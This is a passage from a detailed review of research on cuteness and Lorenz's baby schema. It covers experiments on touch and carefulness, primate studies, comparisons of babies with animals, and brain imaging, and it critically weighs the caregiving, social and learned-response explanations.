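Ohashi and Nittono tested whether contact with a person makes an object cuter. They photographed people sitting at a table, with their faces out of view. Each person either held an object or rested their hands on the table beside it. Two of the objects had high baby schema (a stuffed panda and a stuffed triceratops) and two had low baby schema (cylindrical pillows). In online surveys, 198 people in Japan and 199 in the United States each rated four photographs from 1 to 7.

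Touch made very little difference to how cute the object looked. The effect size was 0.11 in Japan, where it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.121), and 0.13 in the United States, where it was (*p* = 0.021). It was also significant when Ohashi and Nittono combined the two countries (*p* = 0.007), although they hadn't planned that analysis. With an effect this small, a randomly chosen rating of a touched object would be higher than one of an untouched object only about 53 per cent of the time. An earlier experiment with videos of a person presenting a doll found a similar effect of 0.15.

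By contrast, the difference between the stuffed animals and the pillows had effect sizes of 2.82 and 2.38, roughly twenty times as large. Ohashi and Nittono conclude that appearance is the dominant factor. That is probably right, but their comparison exaggerates the importance of infant features, because a stuffed panda, unlike a pillow, has a face and looks like an animal. A fairer test would compare two toy pandas with different proportions.

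It is also unclear whether touch affects cuteness in particular. Ratings of how infantile and how beautiful the objects looked followed a similar pattern, so people may have viewed an object more positively overall when somebody was holding it. Ohashi and Nittono suggest another explanation, that participants may not have distinguished between the three ratings because they gave them all on the same page.

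Touch had a clearer effect when participants guessed how cute the person in the photograph found the object. They apparently took holding as a sign of affection, which may have slightly raised their own ratings. This fits the social view, but people also hold babies to look after them, so a defender of Lorenz could explain it just as well.

Contact can make things look cuter even when they don't resemble babies. Ohashi and Nittono describe an experiment by Shiomi and colleagues in which pairs of children, small robots and cherries looked cuter when they faced and touched each other. Cherries are round, but they don't need care and can't offer company. People may have seen a relationship between the cherries, much as they see a face in the front of a car.

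In 2016 the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach and colleagues proposed that cuteness includes pleasant infant sounds and smells as well as looks. They combined the two views, keeping Lorenz's idea that cuteness protects helpless offspring but arguing that it also engages slower brain processes involved in play, empathy and perhaps moral emotions. Researchers have since studied the role of smell, for example in *The scent of cuteness*, which examines the brain's response to infants' body odours.

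If cuteness works through several senses, most lookalikes have only some of the cues. A cartoon has a baby's eyes and forehead but not the smell. People find photographs cute without any sound or smell, so the response evidently doesn't require every cue, though it would rarely misfire if it did.

### Steadier hands

All the results so far are ratings. *Viewing Cute Images Increases Behavioral Carefulness* (Sherman, Haidt and Coan, 2009) tested whether cuteness changes behaviour, using the children's game Operation. Players use tweezers to lift plastic body parts out of a patient on a board without touching the edges of the holes. Participants played once, watched a slideshow and played again. According to Scientific American's *Monday Pets*, the slideshow began and ended with photographs of houses, and in between one group saw puppies and kittens while the other saw adult dogs and cats.

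The group that saw puppies and kittens improved more. Their grip strength did not change, so greater strength can't explain the result. The first experiment tested only women. According to *Study*, a Skepchick blog post, the second tested 23 women and 33 men with new pictures and found the same pattern. Sherman, Haidt and Coan suggested that sensitivity to cuteness may have evolved to help adults care for delicate children. Two years later, Sherman and Haidt argued that cuteness prompts sociability first.

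Nittono and colleagues repeated the tweezers experiment in Japan, then tried a task that involved no patient. Students counted how often a particular digit appeared in each grid of 40 digits, completing as many grids as they could in three minutes. Between the two attempts at each task, they spent a minute and a half ranking seven photographs. The table shows how much their scores improved on average.

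| Task | Students | Baby animals | Adult animals | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing pieces with tweezers | 48 | 43.9% | 11.9% | not tested |
| Counting digits | 48 | 15.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Slowing down probably doesn't explain the improvement. Students who had seen baby animals took 12 per cent longer on the tweezers task, but in the digit task they got through more grids in the same time. A good mood doesn't explain the improvement either, because students rated the food pictures as more pleasant than the baby animals, yet the food pictures didn't help.

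In a third experiment, 36 students looked for a letter that appeared either as a large shape or as the small letters that formed it. People usually find the large letter faster. This advantage was smaller after pictures of baby animals (*p* = 0.020), which suggests that students were attending more closely to detail. The overall test for a difference among the three types of picture was not significant (*p* = 0.070).

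Nittono and colleagues thought the digit task counted against a purely social explanation, because counting digits involves no interaction with anyone. The task involves no caregiving either, but they suggest that the close attention and watchfulness required to care for a baby carry over to other tasks. A supporter of Sherman and Haidt could say the same about playing with a baby, which also takes close attention.

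These effects may also be smaller than reported. Small experiments that find an effect often overestimate it, and only sixteen students saw each set of pictures in the digit experiment. The difference between the groups that saw baby and adult animals, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 1.7 standard deviations, which is a very large benefit from looking at seven photographs for ninety seconds.

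Later results are mixed. Ziv and Fox (2022), in *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks*, describe two successful follow-ups, one using the tweezers task with 28 students and the other using basketball free throws. Their own, larger experiment had 98 participants, and they registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In one task, participants pressed a key for the word "left" or "right", which sometimes appeared on the wrong side of the screen. In the other, they switched between judging a shape's colour and its form. Participants got faster with practice, but those who saw puppies and kittens did no better than those who saw adult pets.

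A weakness of the first experiment was that participants found the adult pets almost as cute as the young ones, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.1. The second registered experiment in *The effects of viewing cute images* (Fox and Ziv, 2022) largely fixed this, with its 164 participants rating puppies at 4.20 and adult dogs at 2.71. The pictures again made no difference to performance. Results from the first experiment had suggested that cute pictures might help pet owners, but the second found no such benefit for dog owners.

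These results make it doubtful that cute pictures improve attention in general. They count less against the original claim that cute pictures make people more careful with their hands, because neither experiment involved handling anything. Participants also averaged about 22 correct answers out of 24, which left little room for carefulness to improve their accuracy. But extra care should still have affected their speed, and the cute pictures had no effect on it.

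### What both views can explain

Much of the evidence fits either view, because people who want to look after a cute creature usually want to be near it too. Stavropoulos and Alba (2018), in *It's so Cute I Could Crush It!*, showed 54 adults pictures of babies and animals. The participants rated the cuter animals as more approachable and reported stronger feelings of caretaking toward them. Glocker's students said they wanted to look after babies with more infant features, but nobody asked whether they also wanted to play with them, and their answers might have shown the same pattern.

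Stavropoulos and Alba also found that cuter animals gave people a stronger urge to squeeze or bite them, without any wish to cause harm. Neither view obviously predicts this "cute aggression".

Evidence about sympathy has a similar limitation. Steinnes and colleagues cite an experiment by Batson and colleagues in which students read about a patient recovering from a broken leg. The students felt more sympathy and tenderness when the patient was a child, a dog or a puppy than when it was an adult human. This supports a link between vulnerability and concern, but all the patients were injured, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a cute creature that is healthy.

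Steinnes and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments don't show which view is right either. They note that infants need play and conversation as well as food and protection, so wanting to play with a baby could itself be a form of care. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two views, but it makes the caregiving view harder to test. If care includes play, teaching and conversation, almost any friendly response to a baby will count as evidence for that view.

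In *A Theory of Cuteness as Developmental Investment*, forthcoming in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Garsmeur and Baumard argue that children look cutest when they are sociable, curious and eager to interact. In the full abstract, posted by Bownds (2026), they add that adults can seem cute when they are naive, enthusiastic and teachable. On their theory, people seem cute when they are keen but inexperienced, and this prompts others to teach, guide and play with them. Stewart-Williams (2026), in *The Evolution of Cuteness*, finds the case compelling, partly because older children and even romantic partners can be cute.

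To test this theory separately from the idea that cuteness leads to rescue, researchers could describe the same child to some people as frightened and in danger, and to others as safe and eager to learn. Garsmeur and Baumard's theory implies that the second description would make the child seem cuter and increase people's wish to teach it, even if the first makes them more protective.

However, any social account also has to explain Glocker's photographs, in which only the babies' proportions changed and the babies did nothing sociable. Garsmeur and Baumard can answer that these features are signs of youth, and that the young have a lot to learn. The features Lorenz identified would then signal a child who is ready to be taught rather than one who needs protection.

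## The view that the baby schema is neither clearly innate nor shared across species

The caregiving view and the social view agree that people evolved a response to infant features, but disagree about what the response is for. Kawaguchi and Waller question the evolutionary claim that both views share. They accept that people find some faces cuter than others and that this can affect how adults treat babies. But they argue that researchers use the same name for different things, and have mostly assumed that other species share the response instead of testing it.

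Kawaguchi and Waller point out that Lorenz never argued that other animals have a baby schema, only that they might. Many of his successors have been less cautious. For example, *Examining the Link Between Social Affect and Visual Exploration of Cute Stimuli* (2024), a paper on autistic children, calls the response universal and cross-cultural.

### One name for several things

Confusing infants as a category with infant features, which vary by degree, affects what an experiment can prove. Kawaguchi and Waller relate this distinction to a 1983 proposal by Hildebrandt and Fitzgerald that people respond to a baby in two steps. The general look of a baby ("babyishness") produces a positive reaction, and the individual baby's cuteness determines how strong it is. If this is right, one step could be inborn and the other learned. Experiments that compare babies with adults would mainly measure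 the first step, and experiments with altered photographs would measure the second.

Researchers are equally imprecise about the response, using "baby schema effect" for a cuteness rating, a preference or a bodily reaction, which don't always occur together. Kawaguchi and Waller recommend plainer descriptions, such as saying that an experiment tested whether people rate infant faces as more attractive than adult faces.

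The term's meaning has continued to broaden. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (2026) defines the baby schema as infant-like features "spanning visual and linguistic modalities", so even a name can have it. This definition does at least separate the features from the feeling of cuteness they produce. But the evolutionary argument is about infant faces, and it doesn't explain why people would respond to a name.

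### When children start to prefer babies

If the response is inborn, it might appear in children too young to look after anyone, and some evidence fits this. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which preschool children judged the cuteness of human, chimpanzee, rabbit, dog and cat faces of various ages, and their judgements closely matched those of adults. Borgi and colleagues also found that altered proportions affected ratings and gaze in children aged three to six. But by that age children have spent years with picture books, soft toys and adults who coo at babies, so neither result rules out learning.

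Findings about when the response begins also conflict. One study found that children aged 7 to 10 already preferred infants to adults. Another found the preference only at 13 or 14 in girls, and two years later in boys. *Examining the Link* puts the start of the cuteness response at around age two. The confusion of terms probably explains some of this disagreement, because a child could find one baby cuter than another long before preferring babies to adults. It can't explain why the first two studies disagree, since both were about preferring infants to adults.

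Much younger babies have the opposite preference. In *An adult face bias in infants that is modulated by face race*, Heron-Delaney, Damon and colleagues (2017) showed white babies of 3.5 and 6 months pairs of photographs of an adult and an infant, both white or both Asian. The 32 babies who saw the faces upright spent 56.5 per cent of their looking time on the adult when the faces were white, and 24 of them favoured the adult. When the faces were Asian, they spent 51 per cent of their looking time on the adult, no different from chance. Another 32 babies saw the faces upside down and showed no preference.

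Heron-Delaney and colleagues think familiarity explains this. They cite research in which about 80 per cent of a baby's interactions were with people of roughly the caregiver's age, and more than 90 per cent were with people of the baby's own race. They also cite a study in which babies looked longer at faces of the same sex as the person who raised them. An inborn preference for adult faces should have extended to Asian adults too.

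This result doesn't refute Lorenz. Six-month-olds can't look after other babies, so an evolved urge to give care would be of no use to them. Inborn traits can also appear late, as beards do. Puberty might explain why girls came to prefer infants two years before boys did, although adults may also ask girls to help with babies earlier than they ask boys. But the experiment suggests that a few months of experience can make people prefer faces of one age, and adults' preference for infant faces could have a similar origin.

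Kawaguchi and Waller also cite conflicting experiments on whether infant faces attract adults' attention only when the infant and adult are of the same race. If the effect is limited in this way, experience probably matters for adults too. Heron-Delaney and colleagues suggest studying babies from larger families or in day care, who see more young faces. The same comparison in older children would help show whether contact with babies makes babies more appealing.

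### What monkeys and apes look at

Researchers can rule out learning more easily in animals whose upbringing they control. In their review, Kawaguchi and Waller cite a 1966 experiment by Sackett in which young rhesus macaques raised in isolation found pictures of infants rewarding. The macaques couldn't have learned this from other monkeys, so it is probably the best evidence in the review for an inborn attraction to infants. But they were infants themselves and may have wanted a playmate, which would fit Sherman and Haidt's theory better than Lorenz's.

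In another experiment, common marmosets, small South American monkeys, learned to press a lever to see a replica of an infant cast from two-day-old marmosets. Kawaguchi and Tomonaga (2024), in *Assessing the motivational value of infant video clips on chimpanzees*, tested whether videos of infants would be more rewarding to nine chimpanzees than videos of adults, and found no such effect.

The table shows these results alongside those from two other kinds of test. A dash means Kawaguchi and Waller's review reports no such test.

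| Species | Finds the sight of infants rewarding | Looks longer at infants than adults | Infant faces capture attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | Yes | – | – |
| Rhesus macaque | Yes, in young monkeys | – | – |
| Japanese macaque | – | Yes | No |
| Campbell's monkey | – | Yes | – |
| Barbary macaque | – | Yes | – |
| Chimpanzee | No | Yes | No |
| Bonobo | – | No | – |

The evidence that other primates share the human preference for infant features comes mainly from how long they look at pictures. Sato, Koda and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Recognition of Age Class and Preference for Infantile Features*, showed 11 Japanese macaques a picture of an adult or infant macaque, followed by a pair with one of each. Monkeys usually look longer at a new kind of picture. The macaques looked longer at the infant after seeing an adult, but looked at both equally after seeing an infant,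 which suggests that a preference for infants cancelled out the attraction of novelty. Ten Campbell's monkeys, an African species, also looked longer at the infant macaques, although they had never seen a Japanese macaque before.

Sato and colleagues concluded that the preference crosses species boundaries, but they acknowledged that simple visual properties such as roundness or brightness might explain it. *Chimpanzees, but not bonobos, attend more to infant than adult conspecifics* (Kawaguchi, Kano and Tomonaga, 2019) compared how long each ape looked at infants and adults of its own species, and only the chimpanzees looked longer at infants. But according to Kyoto University (2019), neither chimpanzees nor bonobos preferred the infants of other species. Humans do respond to the young of other species, so on this point chimpanzees resemble us less than Campbell's monkeys do. The researchers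 also couldn't tell whether the chimpanzees looked at infants because they liked them.

The attention tests are weaker evidence than their "No" entries suggest. In *Is attentional prioritisation of infant faces unique in humans?*, Koda, Sato and Kato (2013) gave two female Japanese macaques a touchscreen version of Brosch's dot-probe task. After 1,000 trials each, neither monkey responded reliably faster on the infant's side.

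Neither monkey had ever been a mother, and Koda and colleagues thought showing the faces for longer than a tenth of a second might still reveal an effect. Brosch's human participants were only 18 milliseconds faster, and only on one side of the screen. An effect that small is hard to detect even in people, so a test of two monkeys can't show that their species lacks it.

### Colour and shape

Infants of many primate species differ from adults in colour as well as shape. Young chimpanzees, for example, have paler faces. In the 2019 study, chimpanzees spent much less time looking at infant faces when the pictures lacked this colouring.

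Kawaguchi, Nakamura and Tomonaga (2020), in *Colour matters more than shape for chimpanzees' recognition of developmental face changes*, tested colour and shape separately. They trained six chimpanzees to choose one symbol after seeing an infant face and another after seeing an adult face. The three that learned to do this then saw 19 computer-made faces that combined infant and adult colour and shape in varying degrees. The table shows how often a typical chimpanzee would choose the "infant" symbol, as calculated from the published statistical model.

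| | Adult colour | Infant colour |
|---|---|---|
| Adult shape | 6% | 91% |
| Infant shape | 11% | 95% |

The proportions of the face therefore mattered far less than colour. But the chimpanzees' task was to identify infants, and an animal can recognise an infant without wanting to look after it. Kawaguchi and colleagues also cite studies in which skin colour and texture influenced people's judgements of age more than facial shape did. People still find babies with certain proportions cuter, so chimpanzees might too, even if they rely on colour to judge age. Capuchin monkeys have learned to tell infants from adults in grey photographs, so they don't need colour to do it.

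Evidence on whether infant colouring attracts monkeys is also mixed. In one experiment, researchers dyed real rhesus infants and found that females preferred those with a newborn's facial colour. A later experiment with altered photographs found no effect.

### The infant face in five species of ape

The best evidence that other apes share these features comes from the sceptics. *Revisiting the baby schema by a geometric morphometric analysis* (Kawaguchi, Nakamura and colleagues, including Waller, 2023) compared photographs of eight infants and eight adults from each of five species, namely humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, mountain gorillas and Bornean orangutans. The researchers marked 97 points on every face and used a statistical method to identify the main ways in which the arrangement of the points varied. This avoided judging the other apes by a list of features drawn up for humans.

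Two dimensions separated infants from adults particularly well. The first captured infants' shorter, rounder faces, and the second captured their top-heavy face shape, like an upside-down triangle. Both also captured their larger eyes. Using only one of these dimensions, a computer classified about 80 per cent of the 80 faces correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

This supports Lorenz on large, low eyes and, more loosely, on the domed forehead, but it doesn't clearly support the small nose and mouth that later authors added to his list. The results also differed between species. Roundness did not quite reach significance in chimpanzees (*p* = 0.07), and the top-heavy shape did not reliably distinguish human infants from adults (*p* = 0.11), perhaps because chubby cheeks widen the lower half of a baby's face. With only 16 faces per species, some of these differences may be due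 to chance.

Minami and Furuichi (2024), in *Examining infantile facial features and their influence on caretaking behaviors*, applied Glocker's six measurements to 470 photographs of 128 Japanese macaques from a single troop near Kyoto. Infants differed from adults on all six measurements, including nose and mouth size, in the same direction as in humans.

They also followed eight infants as they grew. In four of them, the face was most babyish at about six to ten weeks, not at birth. This gives some support to the argument, made in Lorenz's defence, that human newborns look less cute than older babies because they have fewer of the features on his list. Another proposal is that babies look cutest when they start to move around and get into danger, but Minami and Furuichi found no consistent link between the peak and the infants' first independent movements.

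None of this shows that adult apes or monkeys respond to the features. Young primates have big eyes because eyes finish growing early, and high foreheads because their brains are relatively large, so they would have both even if adults ignored them. To test Lorenz's idea in other species, researchers have to find out whether infants with more babyish faces get more care from their own kind.

Kawaguchi and Waller knew of no such study in non-human animals when they published their review on 19 June 2024. Minami and Furuichi published one the next day. They watched four infant macaques for about eight hours each and found no significant link between how babyish an infant's face was and how long it spent in affectionate contact with its mother or others.

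But the result is too imprecise to show whether babyish faces have no effect in macaques or a large one. Minami and Furuichi scored babyishness as Glocker did, and their published estimates imply that an infant one point higher on this scale might get anywhere from 0.6 to 3.8 times as much contact with its mother.

Minami and Furuichi nonetheless suspect that humans respond unusually strongly, and they consider two explanations. One is cooperative breeding, which makes it useful for adults to find other people's infants appealing. They recommend testing marmosets and their relatives, which also raise their young cooperatively. The marmosets that pressed a lever to see an infant fit this idea, although that experiment didn't vary the infant's face.

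The other explanation is that humans rely on shape because human babies have no special colouring. Bonobo infants have none either, so bonobos should also respond to infant faces. But in the 2019 study, they did not look at infants longer than at adults.

### Dependent chicks and human raters

For *Why do we think infant animals are so cute?* (2015), Daniel Kruger, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of Michigan, showed people photographs of newly hatched birds and reptiles from eight species. The young of four species need parental care, and those of the other four are independent from the start. People rated the dependent young as cuter and more helpless, and were more willing to hold or adopt them.

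Kruger interpreted this as evidence of convergent evolution, in which separate species evolve the same feature for the same reason. On this interpretation, young animals that need care evolved babyish features because these encouraged adults to provide it.

Human ratings can't show that infant features are signals in other species. Biologists call a feature a signal if it evolved because of its effect on those who perceive it. For wild gulls, those perceivers are other gulls, but Kruger asked only people. As Kawaguchi and Waller point out, the species he used included gulls, penguins, crocodiles and lizards, which are not domesticated and are unlikely to have evolved features to win care from humans.

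A simpler explanation is that young that need care may hatch at an earlier stage of development, which would make them both look less mature and depend more on their parents. People could then judge their helplessness correctly even if no parent of that species had ever responded to a babyish face. Researchers could test Kruger's interpretation by altering the appearance of chicks and recording which ones adults of the same species feed.

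The finding still suggests that people's reactions are sometimes a good guide to which young animals need care. But with four species in each group, a few unusually fluffy chicks could change the result a lot.

### Adults with babyish faces

People tend to see adults with babyish faces, which have large eyes, round cheeks and a small chin, as warmer and more honest than other adults, but also as weaker and more naive. The psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz explains this as overgeneralisation. People need to respond appropriately to babies, and they extend part of that response to adults who resemble babies. The judgement is a false positive, since a round face is not good evidence that an adult is naive. The tendency could persist because misjudging some adults usually does less harm than failing to respond to a baby.

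Zebrowitz's account could be true whether or not the response to babies is inborn. People might learn from experience that babies are harmless and helpless, then assume the same of people with similar faces. However, films and stories often give innocent characters round faces and large eyes, so people could have learned the stereotype without generalising from babies.

The account also concerns how people judge a babyish adult's traits, whereas Lorenz described an urge to give care. A juror may think a round-faced defendant is too naive to have planned a fraud, yet feel no urge to look after them. Finding that babyish adults seem trustworthy or weak therefore doesn't show that they prompt care.

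### If the sceptics are right

A response can be unique to humans without being learned. Kawaguchi and Waller themselves suggest that natural selection may have favoured a strong preference for infants especially in humans, because human babies need so much care and many people help to raise them. The response would then be an adaptation that macaques and chimpanzees needn't share.

The experiments with altered photographs would also remain valid, because their results don't depend on where the preference came from. A toy designer could use the results either way. But Lorenz's comparison with releasers in birds would be much weaker, because it depends on the human response being inborn and automatic too.

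If the response is partly learned, a misfire is also harder to define, because the response's proper target would depend on what people had learned to care for as well as on evolution. Tenderness towards a puppy looks like a mistake if the response exists only for human infants, but less so in someone who learned it while growing up with both babies and dogs.

A learned response should vary with experience, so people who have cared for young children should differ from people who rarely meet them. Kawaguchi and Waller report conflicting results on whether parents and non-parents differ in their brain responses to infants. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because people who like babies may be more likely to have them, and pregnancy and parenthood also change hormones. Researchers would learn more by testing the same people before and after they care for other people's children.

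## Whether babies and animals draw the same response in perception and the brain

People's response to puppies may or may not be the same as their response to babies, whether the response to babies is inherited or learned. Lorenz thought that a single response to human babies extends to any animal with enough of the same features. Alternatively, people may have several similar responses. They might like puppies for their fur, their playfulness or the memory of a family dog, and use the word "cute" for both puppies and babies.

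If people respond to puppies for reasons that have nothing to do with babies, tenderness towards a puppy may not be a misfire.

If babies and animals draw the same response, it should depend on the same facial features in every species, and anything that changes how cute puppies look should also change how cute babies look. Seeing babies and young animals should also produce similar brain activity that varies with their infant features. The answer could be mixed, because people might judge cuteness the same way in all species but want to look after only some of them.

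### Altered faces of people, dogs and cats

In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (2014), Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues applied Glocker's method of altering photographs to three species. They measured 20 faces in each of six groups (babies, human adults, puppies, adult dogs, kittens and adult cats), then chose four from each group and made a high and a low baby-schema version of each.

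In the first experiment, 50 British children aged three to six saw the two versions of a face side by side for six seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked longer at the high versions (*p* = 0.026), and this preference did not differ detectably between species. But it came mainly from the adult faces. When the pictures showed babies, puppies or kittens, the children did not look significantly longer at either version.

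Borgi and colleagues suggest that the ability to see small differences between young faces may develop later in childhood. They also acknowledge that children may have stared at the altered adult faces because a grown man with a baby's proportions looks odd, in which case the result would reflect curiosity about strange faces rather than attraction to infant features.

In the second experiment, another 32 children and 58 adults rated the cuteness of the faces one at a time, from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

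| Face | Children: high version | Children: low version | Adults: high version | Adults: low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Human adult | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Puppy | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Adult dog | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Kitten | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Adult cat | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

People rated the high versions cuter overall (*p* = 0.001), but only by about 0.2 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect again did not differ significantly between species (*p* = 0.189), which Borgi and colleagues take as support for a common mechanism.

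The adults' ratings give some reason for doubt, because the alteration raised them by an average of 0.4 points for human faces but only 0.1 for dogs and cats. That gap could be due to chance. Each person saw the high versions of two faces in a group and the low versions of the other two, so differences between individual animals added noise. But a test this noisy could also easily miss a real difference between species.

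Pet owners distinguished between the high and low versions more than other people did. Living with animals may have trained them to notice infant features, or people who are sensitive to cuteness may be more likely to get a pet.

Eye tracking shows that children looked at all three species in broadly the same way. While deciding on a rating, they looked at the eyes far more than the nose or mouth, even after a correction for the size of each region. They also spent a larger share of their looking time on the eyes in the high versions. The eyes drew even more attention in dogs and cats than in people.

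### Human proportions on a cat

Kawaguchi and Waller object that this procedure imposes a human pattern on other animals. Kittens' eyes take up slightly less of the face than adult cats' eyes, so enlarging a cat's eyes does not make it more like a kitten by that measure.

The objection is correct, but it applies to only one of the six measurements. Kittens differ from adult cats on the other five in the same direction as babies differ from human adults. Even the result for the eyes depends on whether their width is compared with face width or head length. Borgi and colleagues scaled every head to a length of 600 pixels, which made the average face 688 pixels wide in kittens and 589 in adult cats, so the eyes were about 103 pixels wide in kittens and 94 in adult cats. Kittens have larger eyes relative to head length, but their faces are so wide that the eyes take up a smaller share of the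 width.

A preference for big-eyed cats would also fit Lorenz's theory. If people's response to human babies extends to cats, they should prefer large eyes whether or not kittens have them, whereas a separate response learned from seeing kittens should lead them to prefer the proportions of real kittens. The altered faces can't show which is right, because the eyes changed along with several other features.

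The published measurements allow a rough test of a simple version of the theory, in which people compare every face with a human baby's. The test applies Glocker's scoring system to the average face in each group, using the babies' averages and standard deviations. For example, the average puppy's eyes take up 12 per cent of its face, compared with 19 per cent for a baby. The standard deviation among babies is one percentage point, so the puppy scores −7 for its eyes. The table shows the mean of the six scores alongside the adults' cuteness ratings, averaged over the high and low versions.

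| Face | Score on the human-baby scale | Adults' cuteness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | 0 | 3.30 |
| Human adult | −3 | 2.30 |
| Kitten | 0 | 3.85 |
| Adult cat | −2 | 2.85 |
| Puppy | −6 | 4.05 |
| Adult dog | −8 | 3.55 |

The scores are approximate because the published standard deviations are heavily rounded. Within each species, the young animal scores higher and is rated cuter than the adult. Between species, the scale predicts cuteness ratings very poorly. Dogs score far below human adults because they have long noses and wide mouths, yet people rated even adult dogs as cuter than babies.

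People therefore can't be judging cuteness only by how closely these six proportions match a human baby's. They may compare a dog with other dogs, or fur and fond memories may add appeal that the measurements don't capture. Borgi and colleagues conclude that infant features only partly explain the appeal of animals.

In a 2012 experiment that Kawaguchi and Waller describe, Little used the difference between the faces of human babies and adults to make the faces of babies, adults and adult cats look more or less infant-like. The more infant-like versions looked cuter, and the effect was similar for all three kinds of face. This is better evidence for a shared standard than the ratings of altered dogs and cats, because a difference taken from human faces also made cats look cuter.

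That standard may not be specific to babies, however. Infant faces are rounder, and Kawaguchi and Waller mention that humans and other primates prefer objects with curved contours. A general liking for curves could make both babies and cats more appealing, even without a specific response to infants.

Results from unaltered animals give less support to a shared standard. In another study that Kawaguchi and Waller review, researchers applied Glocker's measurements to photographs of Barbary macaques and asked people for their first impressions. The researchers expected higher-scoring macaques to look younger and cuter, but the scores predicted neither. Higher-scoring macaques looked healthier and more female instead.

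Real macaques differ in many other ways, which could hide a modest effect of facial proportions. But the animals people meet are also unaltered and vary in many ways, so a feature that makes a cat cuter when a researcher changes it can still explain little about which animals people find cute.

### When puppies change how babies look

People who watch a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upwards, because the part of the visual system that responds to downward motion has become less responsive. Psychologists use such after-effects to test whether the brain processes two things together. If looking at one changes how the other appears, the brain probably uses some of the same processes for both.

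Golle, Lisibach and colleagues (2013), in *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, used this method to compare babies and dogs. In one experiment, 24 people looked at cute or less cute babies and then rated the cuteness of other babies. In a second, 24 different people looked at cute or less cute puppies before rating babies. In both experiments, babies looked less cute after cute faces and cuter after less cute ones. Golle and colleagues concluded that a common mechanism codes the cuteness of human and non-human faces.

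This is the most direct evidence that the two responses overlap, since the puppies weren't altered to look human. But the effect could also arise when people choose a rating. Just as an average singer seems worse after a brilliant one, someone who has just seen several adorable puppies might become stricter about what deserves a high score, even if the brain processes babies and dogs quite separately. If adorable objects without faces shifted the ratings of babies just as much, the effect would probably come from how people use the rating scale.

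In Brosch's attention experiment, human infants sped up responses, but puppies and kittens had no significant effect. Borgi and colleagues report that Brosch's team took this as a sign that the human brain is adjusted to perceive its own species. However, the result doesn't show that people respond differently to human infants than to puppies and kittens, because even the effect for humans was small and uncertain.

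### A response within a seventh of a second

Brain imaging could help because it measures a response without asking anyone what they find cute. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. It shows fairly precisely where the activity occurs but blurs its timing over several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the faint magnetic fields that active nerve cells produce. It can time activity to the millisecond but locates it less precisely.

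Kringelbach, Lehtonen and colleagues (2008), in *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct*, scanned twelve adults with MEG, nine of whom had no children. The participants watched a small red cross and pressed a button when it turned green. In between, they saw the faces of 13 babies and 13 adults for 300 milliseconds each, with happy, neutral or sad expressions. They had no reason to attend to the faces. The researchers had matched the baby and adult faces for size, brightness and emotional expression, and the two sets were about equally attractive.

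About 130 milliseconds after a baby's face appeared, activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eye sockets that helps track rewards. Adult faces did not produce this rise. A region that specialises in faces responded similarly to babies and adults until about 165 milliseconds, when its responses began to differ. Excluding the three participants who were parents did not change the results. Kringelbach and colleagues suggest that the early activity marks a baby's face as special, and that it could be the brain basis of Lorenz's innate releasing mechanism.

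The response is so fast that it is very unlikely to be a deliberate judgement. But its speed doesn't show that it is inborn, because reading is also fast and automatic, and people have to learn it. Kringelbach and colleagues say they don't know how far the response is innate or learned.

The sample was also very small, and the detailed timing came from only the eight people scanned on the newer of two scanners. The babies' pictures came from videos filmed at home, while the adults' came from a standard set of facial expressions, so the two sets of pictures may have differed in ways that matching for size and brightness didn't remove.

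The experiment included no animals, which is its main limitation for judging whether babies and animals draw the same response. It also compared babies with adults as categories, so it can't show which features produced the response. Kringelbach and colleagues list individual features, such as large eyes, and the infants of other species as subjects for later research.

### Whether more babyish faces bring more reward activity

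Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) tested the effect of the infant features themselves in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*. Sixteen women without children rated the cuteness of the 51 altered and unaltered baby faces from the earlier rating experiment while in an fMRI scanner. As the infant features became stronger, activity increased in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain that becomes active when people anticipate a reward. Activity also increased in three other areas, including one that helps people recognise faces.

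The researchers compared all the edited faces with the unedited ones to check whether the editing itself had caused the effect, and found no difference. In the nucleus accumbens, the high versions produced more activity than either the unaltered or the low versions, which did not differ reliably. This is almost the reverse of the ratings by mothers and male students, who rated the low versions below the unaltered faces but the high versions barely above them.

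Three later studies used similar faces and did not find this increase in reward activity. One, by Endendijk and colleagues, recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) in the 33 mothers from the picture-book study. *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* (Bos, Spencer and Montoya, 2018) used fMRI to scan women without children as they viewed the faces on two days, once after a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin and once after a placebo. *What a cute baby!* (Endendijk, Smit and colleagues, 2020) gave mothers the same fMRI task without the spray.

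| Study | Method | Participants | Effect of stronger infant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glocker and colleagues | fMRI | 16 women without children | More activity in the nucleus accumbens |
| Endendijk and colleagues, scalp recordings | EEG | 33 mothers | No difference between high and low versions |
| Bos and colleagues | fMRI | 23 women without children | Less activity in the amygdala |
| Endendijk and colleagues, scanner study | fMRI | 23 mothers | No effect |

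The EEG result is the easiest to reconcile with Glocker's, because scalp electrodes pick up little from structures as deep as the nucleus accumbens, and each mother contributed only about nine usable recordings for each version. In one measure, early responses were somewhat stronger to normal faces than to the low versions, but responses to the high versions did not differ from either.

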